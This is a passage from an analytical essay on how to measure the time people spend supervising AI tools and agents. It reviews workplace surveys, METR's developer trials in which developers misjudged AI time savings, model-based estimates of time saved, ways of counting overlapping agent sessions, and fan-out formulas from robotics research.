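| Work AI Institute | Glean, which sells AI search software for companies | 6,000 digital workers in the US, UK and Australia | Checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts | Over 6 |

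The highest figure is at least three times the lowest, but this doesn't prove that anybody misreported. The Work AI Institute included checking, while Workday asked about work on poor output. If someone checks a report for an hour and finds nothing wrong, that hour is oversight but not correction. The samples also differ, and heavier users of AI will have more output to check.

All three sponsors stand to gain from the results. Zapier, for example, recommends better "orchestration" tools, which it sells. Such interests may influence which questions a company asks and which answers it publicises, but they are no reason to assume the numbers are false.

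The answers behind Zapier's average also varied widely. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents said they spent five hours or more, while 42% said they spent less than three. ITPro adds that those who reported more than five hours were over twice as likely to report lost revenue, clients or deals. Bad AI output may cause both the long hours and the losses. But a group chosen for its high answers will include people who overestimated, and a worker who has just lost a client over an AI mistake may remember the corrections as taking longer than they did.

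Surveys that report checking as a share of something else are even harder to interpret. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and medium-sized businesses spend 26% of their AI time reworking the output, but the headline gives the figure as 26% of the time saved. For someone who uses AI for ten hours a week and saves four, the first version means 2.6 hours of reworking and the second means about one. The website Tech.co ran the survey and published the article.

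Workday says about 37% of the time AI saves is lost to fixing its output, according to Quartz. This figure makes sense only if workers left out the time spent on fixes when they reported their savings. Suppose a worker finishes a job in three hours, including one hour of corrections, and thinks it would have taken five without AI. She will probably say she saved two hours. Subtracting the hour of corrections from those two hours would count it twice.

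Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) avoids some of these problems by asking people how much they edited the output instead of how long they spent. The research institute ran the survey with the polling company Ipsos in July 2026. The 1,106 employed adults surveyed came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses, which makes them more representative than volunteers. They said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and made major changes to or mostly redid 5%.

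People can probably report how much they edited more accurately than how long they worked, since they don't have to add up minutes. But the amount of editing is a poor substitute for hours. A lawyer may read a contract for an hour and change one word, while a colleague makes the same change after a glance. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they said AI had saved them time.

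### What only the supervisor can report

Logs and observers can't capture some parts of oversight. Only the supervisor knows why she opened a file. She may also work out on the train home what is wrong with the agent's plan, or lie awake wondering whether she should have let it change the database. Researchers can ask about these things in a diary or with prompts sent at random times, and her answers will be useful even if she estimates the minutes poorly.

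Asking people how they experience the work can also reveal problems that their hours don't. In the Toronto study by Tajirian and colleagues, clinicians with symptoms of burnout were more frustrated with the health record but didn't report spending significantly more time on it after hours.

Some supervisors also admit to gaps in their checking. In the Work AI Institute's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked. The true share may well be higher, since this is embarrassing to admit.

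## Do people misjudge the time that AI saves them?

To estimate how much time AI saved her, a supervisor has to compare the time she spent with the time the work would have taken without AI. She can be wrong about either, and nobody can observe the second because she did the work only once. Researchers estimate it by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for. With enough tasks, the average time for tasks done without AI is roughly how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken on average without it.

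### METR's trial with 16 developers

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that people misjudge the time AI saves them. Becker and colleagues had the 16 developers list tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed (136 tasks) or without it (110 tasks).

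| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers finished the study thinking that AI had cut their time by a fifth, when their tasks had taken about a fifth longer.

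The 19% is an adjusted figure. The raw average was 34% higher with AI allowed, but those tasks happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. METR corrected for this with the regression

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε,

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The estimated change in time is e^β − 1. A cruder correction, dividing 1.34 by 116/106, gives an increase of 22%.

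### The measured times were also self-reports

METR's main result is based on developers' reports, written after each task, of how long the task took. The trial therefore compares one overall judgement of AI's effect with 246 reports about single tasks, in which developers did not have to judge that effect.

People often misreport durations, but many such errors would cancel out here. If a developer overstates the time for every task by 20%, the ratio between tasks with and without AI stays the same. Errors could produce the result only if they differed greatly between the two conditions. If AI had really cut the time by 20%, developers would have had to inflate their reports by 49% more on tasks with AI than on the others (1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.49). They might have inflated some reports by counting time spent only waiting for the AI, despite the instruction to report active time, but waiting made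 up only about 4% of the time in the labelled recordings.

METR also calculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings and got 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' reported times on the same tasks. This is good evidence that self-reporting didn't create the slowdown. However, the check is less independent if METR first dropped recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, as it did when it analysed activities.

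METR also had to estimate the time developers spent on changes after code review for 27 tasks, because nobody had reviewed the code by the end of the study. It used the average time for such changes. It then tested two extreme assumptions, adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one condition and nothing to those in the other, and vice versa. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other.

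The developers' forecasts were informative, with a correlation of 0.64 with the time tasks took when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. Developers also had some idea of where AI would help. METR found no slowdown on the tasks where developers had forecast savings of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. These forecasts would have helped a team decide which tasks to do with AI, but not estimate how much work it could finish by a deadline.

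### How much can 16 developers show?

Sixteen people are a small sample, and the confidence interval comes close to zero. The interval became somewhat wider when METR allowed for chance in which developers took part as well as which tasks they did. AI quite possibly made little difference to this group's speed. The misjudgement is harder to attribute to chance, since even the lower end of the interval is 22 percentage points above the developers' own estimate. But we can't infer from the trial how common such misjudgement is among other programmers, let alone paralegals or clerks.

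The developers also knew their code unusually well, and the projects averaged over a million lines. There is moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the types of task they knew best. One developer who was new to a tool thought the task would have taken him three hours longer without AI. People working on unfamiliar or smaller projects may well save time. However, this objection concerns the slowdown rather than the misjudgement, since knowing the code well should have made it easier to judge how long the work would take by hand.

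The age of the AI tools is a larger problem for applying the 19% figure today. Developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. The result is now mainly useful as evidence about people's judgement, but their judgement may have changed too, because a large saving is easier to notice than a small loss.

Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Suppose a developer spends an extra 20 minutes having the AI write tests that she would otherwise have skipped. The task takes longer, but she can truthfully say that AI saved her time on what she delivered. METR finally asked developers how AI had affected the time to complete the tasks, and they could conceivably have answered in this sense. The available evidence weighs against this explanation,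 since developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. That comparison relies on small groups and self-reports, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

Finally, AI may have saved the developers effort rather than time. One told METR that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which could be a sensible choice if it made their work easier, even if slower. The developers' estimates were still wrong, because METR had asked about time, but the reduced effort might explain the mistake if people judge how long a task took by how hard it felt.

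### Small tasks timed to the second

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this on much simpler work. Its three experiments, with 2,691 people, used tasks such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists, which all take less than five minutes without help. In the second, some people predicted how long the tasks would take and others did them.

| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Measured |
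|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their unaided times well, so nearly all of the error was in their predictions of the time with AI. They forgot or underestimated the work of using it. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading and using the answer took 37.6 seconds. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it.

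The researchers used separate groups because someone who has already thought about a task may do it faster. The results therefore show how far the average prediction was off, but not how accurate any individual was. They also concern predictions, whereas a supervisor who fills in a survey is usually recalling past work.

Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also more likely to believe that AI was faster. They had practiced for only a few minutes, but METR's developers had used AI for many hours and had only lowered their estimate of the time it saved from 24% to 20%.

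A related experiment with 1,237 people supports the idea that effort affects how people judge time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* that people took about as long with AI as without it but rated the work as less demanding, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Effort and time were only weakly correlated (0.26). If people judge time by effort, they will think AI is faster than it is.

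On one logic problem in that experiment, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer. The AI's explanations were long and hard to follow, so people spent far more time reading them than writing the prompt. The AI needed only about three seconds to answer a typical request, so a supervisor who judges a tool by its response time will miss most of the time she spends using it.

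The evidence on effort is not entirely consistent. In the first of the three experiments, people could choose whether to use AI, and those who worked without it reported slightly less effort than those who used it (1.99 versus 2.11). This could be because people turned to AI when they found a task hard.

### Why experience may not help

Developers in METR's trial would have struggled to notice the 19% slowdown even if they had kept perfect records. On average, each did eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without. The tasks varied widely in length, and the standard deviation of the forecast times was roughly 60% of the average. With so few tasks, the difference between a developer's two averages would have a standard error of about a third of the length of an average task, which is larger than the slowdown. It isn't surprising that developers ended up believing roughly what they had believed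 at the start.

People may also give too much weight to visible successes. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites earlier research that found the share of AI suggestions programmers accept to be a better predictor of how productive they feel than other measures. Accepted suggestions are easy to remember, but the acceptance rate doesn't include the time spent on rejected ones. In METR's trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and solving it himself.

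How productive people feel can also differ from how quickly they work, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers extended programs that others had written with or without AI assistance. The researchers found that the earlier AI use had no clear effect on completion time. One advanced developer who took 134 minutes rated their productivity at 2.7, while another who took three hours gave one of the highest ratings, 4.9 or 5. The first had made a surprisingly large number of changes, so an outsider looking at the output might have guessed that the first developer felt more productive.

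Reported savings do not always reflect enthusiasm, however, because people can like a tool without claiming that it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot. Satisfaction was high, at 86%, but around 60% of respondents said that the tool saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving just 30 minutes.

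*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found more positive results for perceived productivity than for objective measures. This fits METR's result, but much of the gap could come from differences between the studies. As of 2026, METR knew of no study but its own that had combined a survey and a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Apart from clinical trials, which a later section discusses, the evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their real work therefore comes largely from 16 developers. I think the misjudgement is probably real and fairly common, but its usual size is unknown, so METR's gap of 39 percentage points shouldn't be used to correct other surveys.

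### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI was now saving time. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

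METR words the first result as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign refers to the change in time, but this is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains about posts that misread the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The intervals for both results include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable. Even if the figure were exact, 18% less time per task would mean 22% more tasks per hour.

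The main problem is that developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has five tasks that AI shortens from ten hours each to two, and five that take two hours each either way. AI cuts her total from 60 hours to 20, but if she submits only the second five, the trial will show that AI saves her no time.

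METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

METR concludes that the true saving is probably larger than the measured one. This conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, but not on their estimating the average saving correctly. In the first trial, they misjudged the average but were reasonably good at telling the more promising tasks from the less promising ones.

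The follow-up adds little about misjudgement. METR mentions that some developers reported very high speedups, but gives no average to compare with the measured times. If AI did save these developers time, they may still have misjudged how much.

### When AI changes the tasks

Two people can disagree about how much time AI saves without either misjudging it, because AI also changes what people choose to do. METR (2026) calls this task substitution and gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still splits her day equally, so she now finishes eight pull requests instead of four.

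| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her day before AI | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Her day with AI | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

On the old set of tasks, AI makes her 33% faster (8/6). On the new set, it makes her 50% faster (12/8). If a survey asks how long today's work would have taken without AI, she can correctly answer 12 hours and report that she saved four. But without AI, she would have worked eight hours and written fewer pull requests.

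The increase in the value of her work lies between the two figures. If the value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%. More generally, METR shows that

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks,

provided that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. The second condition is doubtful, given the evidence on misjudgement. METR acknowledges that the order could even reverse in practice.

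The figures move further apart as AI improves. If a pull request took five hours without AI and takes one with it, the gains become 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that somebody does only because AI has made it quick. For example, an analyst may use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour that would have taken her a week by hand, but she has saved a week only if she would have built it without AI.

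Substitution is less of a problem in METR's trials because developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI. In everyday work nobody fixes the tasks in advance, so a question about time saved needs to specify which work it covers.

### A survey about speed and value

METR tried to separate speed from value when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

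A few unusual tasks can produce a high estimate of how much AI speeds up someone's work. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours on the website and 36 on other work. Even if AI doesn't help with the other work, the week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, or 3.9 times as long, though the website may be of little use to anyone.

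The survey didn't measure how long tasks took, so it can't show whether the respondents were right. Respondents who looked back to March 2025 estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times by then. METR notes that this resembles what the developers in its first trial believed at the time. Those developers were actually slower with AI, but most of the survey respondents weren't in that trial and did different work, and they were estimating value rather than time saved.

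Some estimates appear to be exaggerated. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. For two of them, it could inspect public results of the work, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may be more realistic because they know about the first trial, or they may be overcorrecting for it. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

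METR asked about value in three ways to see whether people's answers were consistent. They broadly were, although two of the questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers and didn't. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who believes that AI doubles her output will give similar answers to several questions about it, whether or not she is right. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to do so.

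### Asking an AI model how long the work would have taken

Some researchers have a language model, rather than the worker, estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The model can process thousands of records, and its estimates aren't influenced by memories of how the work felt. But like workers' estimates, they aren't based on observing the same work done without AI.

In its study of its staff's transcripts, METR took a model's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI and divided it by the time people spent on the work, counted in ten-minute windows. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven employees. METR also asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days. All their answers were lower than the model-based estimate, most by more than its margin of error.

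This reversal doesn't mean that the employees underestimated the savings, because the model may have overestimated them. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also estimated how long a generic experienced engineer would need, while the employees were mostly doing work they specialised in. The employees may also have overestimated the savings, but by less.

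The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the 34 human estimates that METR used to check them, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But the staff had also estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, rather than timing it, so the comparison shows only that the model's estimates are similar to theirs. If people typically think that work would have taken 50% longer than it really would, a model that matches them perfectly will have the same error. As a better test, METR suggests comparing the method's results with those of a randomised trial.

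Task substitution, in which people do different work because they have AI, also affects these estimates. One employee labelled eight pull requests and said that the equivalent of three and a half of them wouldn't have existed without AI. That work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If it were worthless, a fourfold speedup would fall to about 2.1 times.

Anthropic's researchers used the same kind of estimate in 2025 to predict AI's effect on the whole economy. They used a model to estimate that Claude reduced the time for a task by 80%, or a factor of five. They combined this with an estimate that people regularly used Claude for 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and predicted a productivity gain of about 17% (roughly 0.11 × ln 5). METR objects that the 80% comes from the requests people chose to bring to Claude. A translator may finish a paragraph five times faster with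 Claude without being five times faster at all translation work. METR therefore thinks the 17% is probably an overestimate.

Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each pull request merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It took the middle estimate for each and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they contributed. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

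A person who sleeps can't do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so this looks like strong evidence that AI saved time. If the estimate is right and a contributor worked for 16 hours, AI made her at least 1.5 times as fast. But Epoch AI didn't measure how long anyone worked. It also treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less, or built differently, by hand.

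The judges' estimates of the hours also differed. They ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the median request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If one model's estimate for a day is 25 hours, another's could easily be ten, so the exact share of days above 24 hours is rather arbitrary. The increase in that share is more informative, although the starting value of 2% is uncertain because it represents only two of the 101 days in the first quarter of data.

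Some days may look impossible only because of how Epoch AI assigned work to dates. It spread each pull request's hours over the days on which the contributor had saved changes to it. An engineer who worked on something for three days and saved it all on the third would appear to have done three days' work in one, even without using AI. This can't easily explain the rise in such days from 1% at the end of 2025 to 8% by mid-2026, unless contributors also started saving their work less often.

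## How is time counted when one person supervises several agents?

The developers who told METR that their time was hard to report were working on other tasks while the agent ran. If a second agent is doing one of those tasks, the supervisor has two tasks in progress, and the same ten minutes can count toward both.

When tasks overlap, the way a researcher counts time can reverse the result. Suppose a developer has two tasks that take 50 minutes each by hand. She gives both to agents and switches between them. Each task now takes 60 minutes from start to finish, but she completes both within 70. Measured task by task, AI has slowed her down by 20%, even though it has cut her total time from 100 minutes to 70. In METR's 2025 trial, developers did one task at a time. METR now thinks this design may understate what AI can do, and suggests letting people work on several tasks at once in future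 trials. Researchers would then probably have to compare batches of tasks instead of single ones.

### Three rules for overlapping time

A researcher can count overlapping minutes in full for every agent, split them among the agents, or count them once for the person. METR, for example, counts a ten-minute window if the supervisor typed a message in it. A supervisor might write to agent A at minutes 2 and 18, to agent B at minute 6, and to agent C at minute 14.

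| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full for every agent | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Split among the agents | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Count once for the person | – | – | – | 20 |

Counting each minute once, however many agents a person is supervising, measures how much of her day the agents took up. The total can never exceed the elapsed time, so this is the figure an employer needs to plan her workload.

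Splitting gives the same total but also shows how much of it to assign to each task or client. The equal shares are only a convention. If she spent nine minutes writing to A and one minute typing "yes" to B, each agent's share would still be five minutes. A's share also depends on what else she was doing. In the first window, it would have been ten minutes if she had not written to B.

The full count shows the length of the period over which she was involved with each agent. That is useful for studying a single task, but the 40-minute total is not her working time. A supervisor who writes to three agents in every window of an eight-hour day would appear to have worked 24 hours.

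Whether shared windows are split or counted in full matters a great deal for short sessions. In one session, METR's heaviest user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and a model estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes without AI. METR splits the windows and puts the time saving at 196 times, which implies that it credited him with about four minutes, as it would if each message fell in a window that he shared among five sessions. Counting both windows in full would give 20 minutes and a saving of 39 times. Neither figure allows much time for silently reading 23 evaluations.

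When one person supervises several agents, merging the logs corrects the total time counted under the gap rule but not each agent's share of it. If agents A and B have both stopped, the log doesn't show which result the supervisor is reading unless the program also records which window is in front.

### How many agents do people run at once?

METR defines concurrency as the number of active agents per person, averaged over the time when at least one session is active, so it can't fall below one. Among the seven Claude Code users on METR's staff, the heaviest user averaged at least 2.32 main agents on active days, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Counting open terminal sessions would give a higher number, because the heaviest user had ten or more open, and most of them can't have been running at any given moment.

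Very different working habits can also produce the same average. Someone who runs two agents half the time and one the other half averages 1.5, as does someone who runs six agents a tenth of the time and one the rest. The second person has a much harder job while the six are running.

METR found higher estimated time savings on days with higher concurrency, but this doesn't show that running more agents caused the savings. The heaviest user writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work before he starts an agent, which might save time even if he ran only one. His automatic loops can also inflate his concurrency by keeping an agent active without real progress. The extra agents may also be doing work of little value.

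More recently, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research, for *ParallelPilot*. Eight of the 14 said they most often ran three sessions at once. Individual maximums ranged from three to eight sessions, although one person also described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, the interviewees estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time with several sessions, 48.6% with one and 6.1% without AI. If they ran three sessions whenever they worked in parallel, they averaged about two sessions over all the time they used AI.

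These people were not typical users, since the researchers had asked for volunteers with extensive experience of running more than two sessions. Their figures are self-reported and count sessions, even one that has been waiting 20 minutes for an answer, whereas METR counts active agents. Jellyfish's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from a broader group, finds that users run one or two agents most of the time.

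Much higher figures usually measure something other than one person's supervision of several agents. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's. But a pull request can stay open for days while no agent is working on it and no person is looking at it, and two pull requests in one project may have different supervisors. The figure also depends on the definition of overlap, and rises to 93.3% if pull requests within a day of each other count as simultaneous.

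Subagents can also inflate the count. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) studies coding agents that start helpers, and in the successful cases the main agent combined the helpers' work or chose among their attempts. A person who supervises such a system may have eight agents working for her but talk to only one. METR therefore reports main agents separately from the total, which was 2.74 for its heaviest user. The number of main agents better indicates how often a supervisor has to switch, though eight helpers may well leave her more to review than one agent would.

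The number of main agents a person runs is a poor measure of how much work they can check at once. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, starts research and maintenance tasks in parallel but can focus on reviewing only one significant change at a time.

### Interaction time, neglect time and fan-out

Robotics researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2000s and use three quantities. Interaction time is the attention a robot needs each time its operator turns to it. Neglect time is how long it then works acceptably without attention. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle.

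Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of the operator's time that one robot demands. With IT for interaction time and NT for neglect time, the share is IT / (IT + NT). Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into her whole time:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) gives the same formula as an upper limit for robots that are identical and independent of one another. Suppose a software agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs four minutes of its supervisor's time. While it runs, she can spend four minutes on each of three other agents. Fan-out is therefore 12/4 + 1 = 4, where the 1 is the first agent.

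Each agent takes a quarter of the supervisor's time, so four agents leave her none free. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies have found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would take 75% of her time, so an employer who wanted to stay below 70% would give her two.

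Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, leave out the "+ 1" and divide the time a robot is active after each command by the interaction time. If an agent stops while its supervisor deals with it, its active time is 12 minutes and the result is 12/4 = 3. Both formulas describe the same situation, in which the supervisor has four agents and three are running at any moment while she attends to the fourth. Anyone who claims that a person can "handle four agents" should specify whether the four include the agent being attended to.

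Real agents are rarely identical, so for mixed teams Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to visit all the others. Suppose the supervisor has two agents with the times above and a third that needs two minutes of attention after every three minutes of work. Putting the average times into the formula gives 9/3.33 + 1 = 3.7, which suggests she can manage all three. But the third agent can work alone for only three minutes, so it has to wait whenever she spends four minutes with either of the other two.

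### The cost of switching between agents

Before a supervisor can help an agent, she has to notice that it needs help and recall what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the command. They think regaining the context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

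If the supervisor needs two minutes per visit to remember where she left off, interaction time in the example rises from four minutes to six and fan-out falls to 12/6 + 1 = 3. She is as busy as before, but now spends a third of her active time catching up.

Nobody has a good way to measure those two minutes directly. Cummings and Mitchell tracked the cursor while 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. They could tell when an operator was working on a particular drone, but not when she had finished reorienting herself, so they counted reorientation as part of interaction time.

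They also add the time a drone waits before its operator turns to it (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. In the experiment, unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped the operator.

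The percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software. The researchers also assumed that an operator had missed a problem if a drone needed attention and she wasn't doing anything, so they couldn't tell a missed problem from time spent silently deciding what to do.

If each agent in the example also waits three minutes before its supervisor turns to it, the revised formula gives 12/(6 + 3) + 1, or about 2.3 agents. This waiting reduces what the team gets done, but it is not necessarily oversight time. The supervisor may have spent those minutes helping another agent, in which case they are already counted as time spent on that agent, or taking a break.

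The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues described both problems. They regularly came back to a session to find it had been waiting for an answer. One had concentrated on the details in one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what he had told the agent in another. Half of the 14 keep written notes on their sessions to help them resume work. The notes shorten each return, but writing and rereading them is also oversight time, which a measure based on messages to the agents would miss.

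Long and colleagues also built a tool that shows the state of every session on one screen and summarises what each agent has done. In a trial of short coding tasks, 16 developers completed tickets (small assigned tasks) at a 63% higher rate with the tool than without it. They also supervised one more agent at peak and reported less effort from switching, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Fan-out therefore depends on the display as well as on the agent and the person, and a supervisor who keeps more agents busy isn't necessarily checking them better.

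A researcher could estimate how much time switching between agents adds by having the same people supervise similar tasks one at a time and three at a time. She would count each minute once and compare the active minutes per accepted task. If a task takes 10 minutes when people supervise one at a time and 13 when they supervise three, working in parallel adds three minutes per task. That figure would also include the time spent choosing which agent to visit and sorting out conflicting changes, but an employer deciding how many agents to assign would want to include those.

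### Why fan-out is unstable for software agents

Fan-out varied widely even in simple simulations. Olsen and Wood held races in which eight people at a time guided simulated robots through mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. Robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 5.1. It rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 on a lower-resolution display that forced people to scroll. If changing the maze or display can matter this much, a figure measured on one company's software tasks is unlikely to hold at another company.

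Slower robots also had a higher fan-out, because they took longer to run into trouble. With another type of robot, people kept an average of 4.4 active at the lowest speed and 1.6 at the highest. A slow AI model could raise fan-out in the same way without getting any more work done.

The supervisor's habits affect neglect time too. Olsen and Wood first measured it without a user, by giving a robot a random goal and waiting until it got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone, because users stepped in when they saw trouble coming and set nearer goals when they didn't trust a robot to reach distant ones. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older models are too optimistic because neglect time combines what the robot can do with how the person chooses to divide her attention.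 His model separates the two and predicted fan-out more accurately in three experiments.

The formula is also harder to apply to software agents, because it assumes that performance visibly declines when nobody is paying attention, as when a robot stops at a wall. A coding agent that misunderstands its instructions in the second minute may carry on for another 28, editing files and passing tests. Someone measuring neglect time from the log would record 30 minutes, though the agent worked acceptably for only two.

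Neglect time and interaction time also tend to rise together, because an agent that works longer usually leaves more to review. If an agent runs for 60 minutes instead of 12, but its output takes 20 minutes to check instead of four, fan-out is still four. Longer turns alone therefore don't show that a person can supervise more agents. The easiest way to raise fan-out is to check less. If a person approves each 12-minute turn after one minute of checking, the formula gives 12/1 + 1 = 13 agents.

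The formula also uses averages, while real turns last from a few seconds to hours. Suppose the supervisor has four agents that still run for 12 minutes and need four minutes of attention on average, but both times vary randomly, following the exponential distributions of a standard queueing model. Each agent then waits an average of about four minutes for her attention, because agents sometimes finish close together. She also has nothing to review about a fifth of the time, because sometimes all four are running. An average of 2.4 agents are running, compared with three if every turn and review took exactly the average time.

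Finally, agents that work on the same software are not independent. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have. The formula does not account for this work because it belongs to no single agent.

Because of these problems, measuring fan-out directly may be better than calculating it. Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could use and, at regular intervals, counted how many were making progress. An employer could do the same with software agents with little effort, but somebody who isn't supervising the agents would have to judge whether the progress was real.

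## Can background monitoring be measured?

A supervisor with four agents can look at only one at a time, but the other three may still take some of her attention. A single agent can also take some of it while she answers email. The usual methods miss most of this background monitoring. Logs don't record her wondering whether an agent is stuck, and an observer who sees her typing an email will record email. Interruption rates give only indirect evidence of monitoring.

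Her own reports are unlikely to provide the missing data, since few people remember every passing thought about an agent that turned out to be fine. Studies that ask developers about watching agents also get very different answers. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents. In interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 10 of the 12 daily users said they often did. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the 203 developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Some of the difference may be real, as Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their developers watched so little because they gave agents small, quick tasks. But "watching" can also mean anything from reading every line to glancing occasionally.

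### Measuring the work that doesn't get done

If monitoring an agent takes attention away from other work, that work should suffer. Suppose a supervisor answers 30 messages in an hour with no agent running, and 26 similar messages in an hour with one running in the background. She normally needs two minutes per message, so the four missing messages represent eight minutes' worth of work. In general,

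lost work = t × (1 − r₁ / r₀),

where t is the length of the period, r₀ is her rate of work without the agent and r₁ is her rate with it. Here that is 60 × (1 − 26/30) = 8 minutes.

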